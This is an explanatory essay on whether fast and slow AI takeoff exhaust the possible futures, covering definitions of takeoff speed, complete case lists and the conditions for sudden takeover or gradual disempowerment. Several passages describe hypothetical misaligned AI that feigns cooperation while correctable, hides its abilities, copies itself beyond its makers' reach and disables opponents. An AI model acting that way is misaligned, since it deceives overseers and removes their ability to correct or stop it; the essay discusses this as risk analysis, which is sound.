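# Whether fast and slow takeoff cover every way AI development can unfold

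## The argument that both fast and slow AI takeoff end in catastrophe

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it, or to the economic upheaval that such AI would cause. Writers on AI risk have disagreed about its speed since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might get far ahead of everyone else in much less time. Speed seemed to matter because a slow takeoff would give people warning and time to prepare. Some argue, however, that both kinds of takeoff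 end in catastrophe, because a fast one leads to a sudden takeover by AI and a slow one to a gradual loss of human control.

### Takeoff and the two catastrophes

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most of the tasks that people do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), report that "superintelligence" can mean either AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. AI might go from human level to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most or all AI research and each generation of systems builds a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the key issue to be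 the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself.

Small differences in that return could matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about thresholds, using nuclear fission, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). When each neutron in a lump of uranium yields slightly less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out. If adding a little more uranium raises that figure above one, the reaction runs away, although the underlying mechanism is the same.

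The usual scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months to years, and a slow one as decades to centuries. Other writers set different boundaries.

In the story of sudden takeover, AI systems seize decisive power over humanity in a short, recognisable episode. A company trains a system whose goals differ from what its makers wanted, and nobody notices because the system cooperates while people can still correct it or switch it off. Then its abilities jump, perhaps through self-improvement. It copies itself to computers outside the company's reach, gathers money and machinery, and disables anyone who could stop it. The system would have reason to do this even without hating people, because almost any large goal takes energy and materials that people also use, and people might interfere.

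*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually, without any AI system plotting against them. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without human work and thought. In the paper's account, AI gives firms a reason to replace workers with more competitive machines, and firms that hold back lose to those that don't. Wages shrink, so consumers have less power to decide what the economy makes. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that have grown rich on AI lobby for laws and promote opinions that favour more of it, so each loss makes the next one harder to resist. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence events.

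### The argument in premises

Put together, the two stories yield what one may call the two-case argument:

1. AI takeoff will be either fast or slow.
2. If takeoff is fast, a sudden takeover follows, and that is a catastrophe.
3. If takeoff is slow, a gradual loss of control follows, and that is a catastrophe.
4. Therefore AI development ends in catastrophe.

Logicians call this form a constructive dilemma. It is valid, meaning that if the three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Similarly, a traveller who knows that landslides have closed both the coast road and the mountain road can conclude that the town is cut off only if there is no other way in, such as a ferry.

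The argument is appealing because it seems to block a common reply. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records the reasoning that physical and infrastructural constraints rule out a fast takeover, so society has time to observe, debate and respond to the early signs. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes one possible version of such a world, in which AI reaches average human intelligence in 2070, matches Einstein in 2120 and has an IQ of 340 by 2190. By 2050 people have long since noticed the trend, and for fifty years after 2070 some of them are still smarter than the machines. If premise 3 is true, this extra time does not prevent catastrophe.

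Critics have challenged both premise 2 and premise 3. Even the claim that a fast takeoff means catastrophe depends on a chain of six conditions, any of which might fail, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). For instance, if an AI system needs slow physical experiments to learn what it lacks, the fast route to catastrophe fails however intelligent the system is.

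Premise 1, the claim that takeoff is fast or slow, is the one at issue here, and writers tend to pass over it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty to regulate AI, states that the literature discusses two scenarios, a slow takeoff that takes years and a fast one that takes months or even minutes. Many people do talk this way, but as a premise, "fast or slow" makes two claims, that a takeoff will happen and that it will have one of two speeds. Defining "slow" as everything that isn't fast would make the premise true, but then premise 3 would be true only if catastrophe followed even in a world where AI stops improving next year.

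### Who argues this way, and how strongly

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala gave an early list of both fast and slow routes by which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and argued that each could be enough by itself. He was replying to critics who had complained that stories of AI catastrophe require many events to all happen, such as the system escaping, growing powerful, and doing so before anyone notices. Three of the routes are sudden. In a hardware overhang, computing power advances faster than software, so when someone finds an algorithm for general intelligence, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AI systems. In a speed explosion, AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and so designs the next generation sooner. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs smarter AI, which can in turn design still smarter AI. The fourth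 route is gradual. Employers automate work to save money, the remaining tasks demand adaptability, and this strengthens the incentive to build more general AI and hand control to it. The routes can also combine, since AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to advance suddenly.

This argument resembles the two-case argument but has a different logic. Sotala claims that each route could end in disaster, so safety requires blocking all of them. This doesn't imply that any of the routes must occur. In the abstract of a later book chapter, which covers many more variations, Sotala again claims only that there are multiple ways for things to go wrong, any one of which "could lead to disaster". Adding routes makes catastrophe more probable, but it doesn't show that the list of futures is complete.

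Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the full conclusion. They think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but they write in their supplement that their case does not depend on one: "It doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly." Their case requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think speed matters because nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and people who wait until AI is slightly better than them at everything may have almost no time left.

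In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier wrote that everything after the intelligence explosion in the book's argument depends on it. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the takeover story in the middle of the book deliberately features AI that cannot improve itself much until well after humanity has lost power. Harms wrote that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome even if progress is relatively slow. Collier conceded in a comment that her wording had been too extreme, but she maintained the narrower claim that the story needs a radical break between the dangerous system and its predecessors. In the book, engineers set an AI system called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. On Collier's reading, Sable finishes with a wholly new ability and desire to escape, and takes over the world within months.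 Another commenter disagreed, saying that Sable has more of the same general problem-solving ability as earlier systems, along with a few upgrades from its makers.

Harms is plainly right about what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but it is harder to say whether the claim is true. That depends largely on the idea that humanity gets only one attempt. Harms compares a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human ones) to an asteroid on course for Earth. Even if people had already studied similar asteroids, they would have only one chance to deflect this one, because a miss would kill everyone. Collier answers that an AI's ability to take over the world also depends on the people defending against it. A wide range of systems may outdo human experts and still be unable to take over, and what people do while AI is in that range affects the outcome. Harms grants that a long, slow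 period of working with weaker systems would help. The asteroid comparison is therefore a reason to expect a final test at any speed of progress, but it does not show that people will fail that test, and it supports little more than the claim that catastrophe is "the likeliest outcome".

Unlike the two-case argument, Yudkowsky and Soares's position doesn't rely on gradual loss of control, because the catastrophe they expect after slow progress is still a takeover. They also can't believe that "fast or slow" covers every future, because they recommend a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, and their title makes the catastrophe conditional by beginning with "If".

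Raymond Arnold's forum essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) gives the clearest argument that even a gentle takeoff can end with humanity dying out. Arnold optimistically assumes that superintelligence has a moderate chance of being somewhat nice, that experiments on near-human AI teach useful lessons about later systems, and that defensive systems catch AI that tries to seize power. The essay does not assume a full solution to the problem of making AI reliably share human values. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would then die within 10 to 80 years, dwindle, or become digital copies under circumstances that make their consent doubtful.

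The mechanism is evolution. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. Some lineages of them will try to take as many resources as they can, and one such lineage is enough. While the solar system still has untapped matter and energy, generous AI can leave Earth alone without giving up much. Once those run out, lineages that take more outgrow lineages that take less. Because machine generations pass hundreds or thousands of times faster than human decisions, this could happen within the lifetime of people now alive. Arnold illustrates the temptation with the computer game *Factorio*, in which the player has crash-landed on a planet and only wants to build a rocket and go home. Arnold tried to spare the native creatures but still found the oil under their colony very hard to pass up.

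Arnold replies that superintelligent minds could probably see this coming and agree to prevent it. That would count as a solution, provided that they agree while those who care about anything people value are still dominant. A commenter raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone can predict this far ahead. An observer of the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains and ships, but could not have foreseen everything that would follow from them. The doubt has force against a chain of events this long. Arnold claims only moderate confidence, and calls both the 80-year figure and the optimistic starting assumptions very unrealistic.

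Two of those assumptions matter for premise 1. Arnold stipulates that a global halt is politically infeasible, which rules out one alternative to takeoff. The essay also assumes a takeoff that is smooth but not slow on Bostrom's scale, since superintelligence arrives early enough for the whole process to finish within decades.

Other authors make weaker claims. Kulveit and colleagues claim that incremental progress "poses a substantial risk" of human disempowerment, not that disempowerment follows. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post, makes a still weaker claim, that slow takeoff is more likely to go well on the whole but is not unambiguously safer. Neither claim can serve as premise 3. Suppose that catastrophe had a 90% chance after a fast takeoff and a 40% chance after a slow one. A world certain to have one or the other would then face a risk somewhere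 between those figures, which is alarming but doesn't show that catastrophe will follow.

The people who come closest to holding the whole argument are adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine. They expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, by routes that range from a sudden hostile takeover to a gradual handover of economic, political and social functions. Their confidence varies widely. In personal estimates reproduced by Amadori and colleagues, Yudkowsky puts the risk of extinction above 95%, while Paul Christiano, his opponent in a later debate over takeoff speed, puts it at 50%. The doctrine also assumes that someone builds superintelligence. The full two-case argument is therefore mostly a composite, made by combining one author's account of a fast catastrophe with another's account of a slow one and stating both with more certainty than their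 authors did.

### Futures that are neither fast nor slow

Some people expect neither a fast nor a slow takeoff. Amadori and colleagues distinguish them from those who expect extinction and those who expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world. This third camp thinks AI will take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without overturning the basic structure of economies and states. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual catastrophe assume uninterrupted technical progress and a society that slides towards ruin without meaningful opposition. Real societies fight over new technologies and adopt them at different speeds, so a trend may branch or reverse.

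Five kinds of future should be considered separately. In a technical plateau, AI abilities stop rising because of scientific or engineering limits. In a halt, progress stops or nearly stops because of a ban, a pause or a shortage of money, chips or energy. A takeoff of moderate speed lasts months or years, longer than a weekend coup but shorter than a decline over generations. Under uneven automation, AI takes over some kinds of work years before others, so no single speed describes the whole process. If AI is a normal technology, it spreads through firms and institutions at the pace of earlier inventions, and people remain in charge of it.

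A future can fall between "fast" and "slow" and still meet every condition for a takeover, so a gap in premise 1 does not by itself show that people would be safe. Assessing each future therefore means asking whether it really falls outside both categories, whether it lacks a condition that both catastrophe stories require, and how well it fits the evidence at the end of 2026.

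## How takeoff speed is defined and when a list of cases is complete

Whether every takeoff must be fast or slow depends on the definitions of "fast" and "slow". Bostrom used the words to describe how long a takeoff lasts. Paul Christiano used them to describe a pattern of economic growth, and other writers use them to describe whether AI progress jumps or follows its earlier trend. The same future can be fast on one definition and slow on another, and some futures fit neither word.

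### Bostrom's three durations

Bostrom set out his scale in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The question behind it, in the wording of *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, begins with "If and when". If and when someone builds a machine with human-level general intelligence, how long will it be before a machine is radically superintelligent? The length of a takeoff is then a subtraction:

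takeoff time = date of strong superintelligence − date of human-level AI

Bostrom uses "strong superintelligence" to mean intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. Takeoff time runs from when AI reaches human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence. If AI never reaches human level, or reaches it and improves no further, there is no takeoff time to classify as fast or slow.

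A slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense still ends in superintelligence, so a takeoff that never finishes does not count as slow, even though it goes on forever. If AI reaches human level in 2030 and is still there in 2500, it has not made the transition at all.

The more obvious omission from "fast or slow" is Bostrom's own middle class, the moderate takeoff of months or years. He had reasons to take it seriously. His model of the growth of machine intelligence is

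rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles and difficulty stays the same, improvement goes twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and researchers. He expected it to rise much more after "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He also thought that difficulty would probably hold steady or fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. Anyone who borrows his scale and keeps only the two ends has therefore thrown out part of what he thought most likely.

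The reading guide disputes the argument and uses Google to illustrate how far off crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their total working time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a project depends on its own products for nearly everything it does.

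The scale has smaller gaps too. A three-week takeoff is longer than days and shorter than months, so strictly speaking it has no class, though setting a boundary, such as one month, would fix this. Deciding when a takeoff begins is harder. A commenter on the reading guide pointed out that an AI system which already has other advantages over people, such as reading extremely fast, would surpass them as soon as the quality of its thinking caught up. Human-level AI and superintelligence might then arrive almost together, and the takeoff would count as fast even after thirty years of steady progress.

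Tom Davidson's model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses an earlier starting point than Bostrom's definition. It measures the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but 5% would be too low, because a few isolated successes such as automated driving could reach it, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The two definitions can give very different lengths for the same takeoff. If AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2027 and all of them in 2033, and became strongly superintelligent a week later, the takeoff would last six years by Davidson's definition and perhaps a week by Bostrom's.

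### Contraries and contradictories

In logic, two statements are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are contraries, since the soup may be lukewarm. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "the soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot". An argument by cases needs an exhaustive list, meaning one on which at least one entry must be true. A pair of contradictories is always exhaustive, but a pair of contraries is exhaustive only if something else rules out both being false.

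On Bostrom's scale, "fast" and "slow" are contraries, and they can both be false in two ways. The takeoff may last eighteen months, which is neither fast nor slow, or AI may never reach human level, in which case there is no takeoff. Adding a moderate speed to the list covers the first case but not the second. Replacing "slow" with "not fast" would cover both, but it would make premise 3 much harder to defend.

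### Christiano's test by world output

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that avoids the term "human level". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Output has to grow by about 19% a year on average to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

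Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output since prehistory for times when output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled within four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, having never before doubled within four thousand. A doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably also qualifies, but records from that period are sparse.

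A takeoff can meet the definition of slow and still be startling to live through. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which AI can replace people in any work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people did. Growth in AI output alone roughly doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output pushes it past doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of the world economy to three-quarters of it in five years.

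Christiano designed the test for a particular dispute. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents it, growth will become extremely fast at some point if the idea of an AI revolution is right at all, and the question is whether a gentler boom comes first. Among people who accept the idea of an AI revolution, defining a fast takeoff as any takeoff that is not slow does little harm. But the two definitions give strange results when they are used as a list of everything that might happen.

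Consider three economies that never double within a year. One grows at 3% a year for ever and doubles about every 23 years. Another speeds up to 10% and stays there, doubling every 7.3 years, so that it grows by 46% in any four. The last grows at 25% for four years, which multiplies it by 2.4, and then falls back to 3%. How these count depends on how one reads Christiano's sentence when there is no one-year doubling for anything to come before:

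- On a strict reading, both doublings must happen, the four-year one first.
- On a loose reading, a four-year doubling must happen, and no one-year doubling may come before it.
- On a conditional reading, a four-year doubling must come first if a one-year doubling ever happens.

| World economy | Slow, strictly? | Slow, loosely? | Slow, conditionally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year for ever | No | No | Yes |
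| Settles at 10% | No | No | Yes |
| 25% for four years, then 3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25% for four years, then 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3%, then suddenly 100% | No | No | No |

If "fast" means "not slow", then on the strict and loose readings a world that grows at 3% a year forever counts as a fast takeoff. Premise 2 would then imply that AI suddenly seizes power in a world where it has barely affected the growth figures. On the conditional reading, which AI Impacts used for its historical check, the same world counts as slow, because it never has a one-year doubling that could violate the condition. Premise 3 would then imply that people lose control in that world. The two-case list is complete on every reading, but only because it classes stagnation as a fast or slow takeoff when it is neither.

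It would be cleaner to ask first whether output ever doubles within a year, and then whether a four-year doubling came before it. Exactly one of three cases must hold: slow takeoff, fast takeoff or no explosion. "No explosion" would still cover very different outcomes. After thirty years, an economy growing at 3% a year is 2.4 times its original size, while one growing at 10% is 17 times. Both count as "no explosion", but people in the second have lived through an upheaval and may have lost a good deal of control.

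The test also has trouble with sudden takeover. Yudkowsky thinks that slow regulators, and AI systems that hide what they can do, may keep growth looking ordinary until disaster strikes. If everyone then dies, output in the usual sense falls to zero and never doubles within a year, so on the conditional reading this counts as a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests avoiding this result by counting whatever the machines go on to produce for their own purposes. But then whether the catastrophe counts as fast or slow depends on the output of an economy without humans.

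### Continuous and discontinuous progress

Partly because of such confusions, some writers prefer to ask whether AI progress will be continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum essay, calls progress discontinuous if it switches to a new growth mode, which shows up as a step in what AI can do or in how quickly it improves. One can measure a step in years of progress at the earlier rate. The essay gives firearms as an example of continuous progress. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. The musket and the rifle came later. Nuclear weapons were discontinuous, because a fission chain reaction does not occur at all until many separate breakthroughs are combined.

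Once people agree on a measure and a trend, progress either breaks from the trend or does not, so every case is either discontinuous or continuous. But it is hard to agree on either the measure or the trend. World output over the past ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve, yet on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI system whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 a few years later, the system transforms society. The IQ curve has no break, but anyone watching society would think there had been one.

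Even with a settled measure, this pair cannot support premise 1, because continuous progress can go at any speed. Smooth levelling-off and hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, are both continuous. If successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Real growth would reach a physical limit first, but until then it would have no jumps, and the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test.

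The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage because a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner by the calendar. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that if progress is continuous, AI systems below human level already speed up research to some extent, so research of a given difficulty finishes earlier than it would if all the help came at the end. Someone who hears "slow takeoff" and pictures decades to prepare may have misunderstood what the speaker expects.

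### Capability, research, use and politics run at different speeds

What AI can do, how much of AI research it carries out, how widely the economy uses it and how governments respond can also change at different rates, although a single speed suggests a single process.

Recent growth rates differ widely depending on what is measured. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, reports that the length of software tasks leading models could complete on their own about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in under two years, though it doesn't imply that models can work as independently on other kinds of tasks. ChatGPT's weekly users increased about fourfold between mid-2024 and late 2025. World output usually grows by about 6% in two years.

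AI's contribution to AI research need not grow at the same rate as any of these. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* supposes that a programming assistant does 1% of the work of creating the next AI system, that later systems might do 5% or 50%, and that a system able to do anything people do could do all of it. In that essay, takeoff is what happens when this feedback starts to speed up progress. The essay contrasts this with a world without takeoff, where past AI progress does not speed up future progress and the field advances at a constant rate. Such a world might still reach superintelligence, in which case it would have had no takeoff in the essay's sense but a slow or moderate one in Bostrom's.

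Economic statistics can also understate how much AI has done. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes far cheaper and half on goods it does not affect. If the affected goods become 10 times cheaper, the original basket costs 55% of what it used to. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50%. A thousandfold difference in productivity therefore barely changes a price index built on that basket.

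Political response is the least regular of the four. An AI company may develop several generations of technology in five years, which may be barely enough time to agree on a treaty. Governments can also reverse direction. The Government Office for Science notes that US policy moved away from putting safety first and towards growth with little regulation.

If each of the four processes could only be fast or slow, there would be sixteen combinations, and only two of them would have all four at the same speed. The sixteen are not equally likely, since AI that does most AI research will presumably improve faster. But anyone who describes a whole future as "fast" has to say which process is fast and whether the others are fast too.

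When fast and slow takeoff are defined by different measures, both can be true at once, so they are not even contraries. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, a slow takeoff might show up as economic growth of 10–30% a year before a further acceleration, while in a fast one AI's abilities increase dramatically within perhaps days or hours. Both descriptions could fit a world in which AI's abilities increase dramatically in a week and the economy then grows at 20% a year for several years while people and machines build factories and power stations.

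### What makes a longer list complete

Researchers have drawn up fuller lists of AI futures, for different purposes, and few of them claim to have covered everything. One that does is the work of Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways in which AI could harm whole societies. They borrowed the method of fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure that they have considered every way in which a machine can fail. A fault tree starts from the event that the engineers want to prevent and splits it again and again. As long as the branches at each split cover every possibility, so do the end points. Critch and Russell begin with the condition that AI has brought about harm on the scale of a society, and then ask up to five questions:

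1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the outcome was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
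5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and if not, it is criminal weaponisation.

Each question is answered yes or no, so any harm of this size falls into one of six categories. The opening question filters out cases that the later ones can't handle. Those later questions are about what the creators expected or wanted, so they make sense only if there are identifiable creators with shared intentions. Critch and Russell criticise Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for presuming such a shared intention, which may not exist when harm comes from many AI systems built for different purposes. They assign those cases to diffusion of responsibility, a category they describe as a hedge against gaps in the others. Bostrom's scale has no similar category for cases that the others miss.

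TASRA's tree covers every way a disaster on this scale could come about, but it gives no reason to expect one. Because the tree contains only harms, it would need a first question about whether AI harms society on that scale at all in order to cover all AI futures. It also doesn't sort harms by speed. Diffusion of responsibility includes the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes before people reversed the damage. It also includes an imagined "production web" of automated companies that slip out of human control over years.

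Critch and Russell also point out that a complete list can be worthless. For example, dividing all harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but uninformative.

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover in 2021 and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of wrong goals the systems have. People may have trained the systems towards the wrong target, or the systems may have picked up some other goal during training. Clarke and Martin did not claim to cover every risk. They cited a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers estimated that three of the stories accounted for about half of existential catastrophes from AI.

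Clarke and Martin's comparison separates speed from the number of systems involved, which the two-case argument tends to conflate. A single project or system still ends up dominant in one of their slow stories, while in a fast one, the "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent over several months and divide up the world between them. Clarke and Martin count that story as fast because abilities rise far more quickly than past progress would suggest, but a transition of several months is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Hanson, the gradualist of the 2008 debate, also separated the two. He thought that machine intelligence could make world output double within months, but doubted that one project would leave all the others behind.

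Some lists start with the question of whether AI changes much at all. In *Five Worlds of AI*, published in 2023, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak first ask whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation recognisably continues, and then whether the result is good or bad. Civilisation continues in the pleasant "Futurama" and the oppressive "AI-Dystopia", and is replaced by something else in the utopian "Singularia" and the catastrophic "Paperclipalypse". They took the format from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds according to how certain open questions about computational difficulty turn out.

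Arranged like this, the five worlds look as complete as TASRA, but Aaronson and Barak chose them as extreme cases and expected that the future might be a mixture. "Good" and "bad" don't cover every future, because one can be wonderful for some people and miserable for others. Aaronson and Barak add that humanity could move from one world to another. Impagliazzo's worlds don't allow this, because which of them is real is already a fixed mathematical fact, even if nobody knows it. Moving between worlds is also hard to reconcile with *AI-Fizzle*, a short reference page that uses the name only for futures in which transformative AI is never created. By that definition, people who thought that AI had fizzled and then saw it transform everything would have been wrong about which world they were in.

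The British scenarios show how selecting from a complete grid of cases produces an incomplete list. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, with the help of more than 70 experts, identified five major uncertainties about AI in 2030: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

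The 32 scenarios covered only the extremes, and real outcomes may lie between them. Judgements about what could happen cut these to 13, but a vote then cut the list to five, removing eight scenarios that had already been judged coherent. Voting is a sensible way to choose exercises for civil servants, who cannot rehearse 13 futures, but the resulting list cannot support an argument by cases.

The June 2026 update separates job losses from AI adoption, which brings the number of uncertainties to six, and places each on a five-point scale. A full grid would have 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The update again describes five scenarios, which "are not intended to be exhaustive", and says the real future will combine elements of several. The scenarios leave out UK government intervention because officials use them to test possible interventions.

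Two of the five scenarios show that capability alone does not determine what happens. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress has slowed by 2030 and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", adoption is much wider, many more people lose their jobs, and security measures are less effective. According to the update, AI abilities will keep increasing, so even its slowest trajectory does not cover a world where progress stops.

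One can build a complete list of takeoff cases by borrowing from TASRA. The first question is whether AI ever reaches human level. If it does, the second is whether it goes on to strong superintelligence. If it does that too, the third is how long the transition takes, with firm boundaries at, say, one month and ten years. The answers give five cases. Fast and slow takeoff are two of them, and the other three are that AI never reaches human level, that it reaches human level and goes no further, and that it has a moderate takeoff.

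The list still assumes that AI reaches human level on a particular date. If AI can prove theorems better than any mathematician ten years before it can look after a hospital ward, people could defend several dates, and the same history might count as a slow takeoff by one date and a fast takeoff by another. Critch and Russell's hedge works here too. Before asking how long the transition takes, one can ask whether AI reaches human level in all the main kinds of work at about the same time, and put all the histories where it doesn't into a single separate category.

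## What sudden takeover and gradual loss of control each require

Even a complete list of possible takeoffs doesn't show which ones end in catastrophe. That depends on what must be true before AI can seize power or people can gradually lose it. Writers on AI risk seldom list these conditions together, but their scenarios have much in common.

A sudden takeover needs what a detective looks for in a suspect:

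1. Means: AI systems, alone or together, can overpower the human institutions that would resist them.
2. Motive: those systems have goals that conflict with people staying in control.
3. Opportunity: they get a chance to act before anyone stops them.

Gradual loss of control has a different list:

1. Replacement: AI can take over most of the roles that make institutions depend on people.
2. Competition: those who replace people with AI do better than those who don't.
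3. No way back: by the time people want to undo the change, they can't.

If even one condition on a scenario's list is missing, that scenario will not happen. The future may still turn out well when all of them are met, since an AI system with means, motive and opportunity could bungle its attempt to take over.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that some writers think extreme abilities in a few areas would give a system the means to take over. The usual argument that it would also have a motive is that almost any large goal gives a system reason to gather resources and prevent interference. Bostrom adds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips kills everyone.

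### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of gradual loss of control. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and states need human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because every known society has had this need. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but their influence weakens once AI does the work. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

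In the economy, earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but AI might soon do the new tasks better too, including making management decisions. Training a surgeon takes years, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can handle. People who expect AI to take over a kind of work may also stop investing in the skills for it, which makes human workers even less competitive. The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms.

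People could lose control of culture too, even though it consists of their ideas and tastes. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. When AI systems write much of what people read, keep them company and pass ideas to one another, an idea can spread without doing people any good.

Governments that live on oil revenue are a precedent for a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and they can often ignore their people. But even a dictator needs officials and soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and regimes have fallen when soldiers refused. Automated police and armies would remove that check.

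The last example shows that "most roles" is only a rough measure of replacement. An army could automate 95% of its work and still depend on people if a person had to pull the trigger. How much power people keep depends on whether an institution can do without the roles they still hold.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose control even if researchers stopped AI systems from seeking power or scheming.

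### Would people notice and resist?

People would presumably notice that they were losing influence, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing helps only people who can still act, and that votes, wages and strikes would all be giving people less and less influence. They also doubt that checks and balances would help. A government can usually restrain companies, and an angry public can restrain a government, but only while at least one of these still answers to people. If AI is pushing people out of all of them at once, none can correct the others.

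Jedlička thinks that this account leaves out negative feedback, meaning responses that push a system back towards its earlier state. In the disempowerment story nearly every reaction makes matters worse, but history contains plenty of reactions that pushed back against change. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different laws and institutions.

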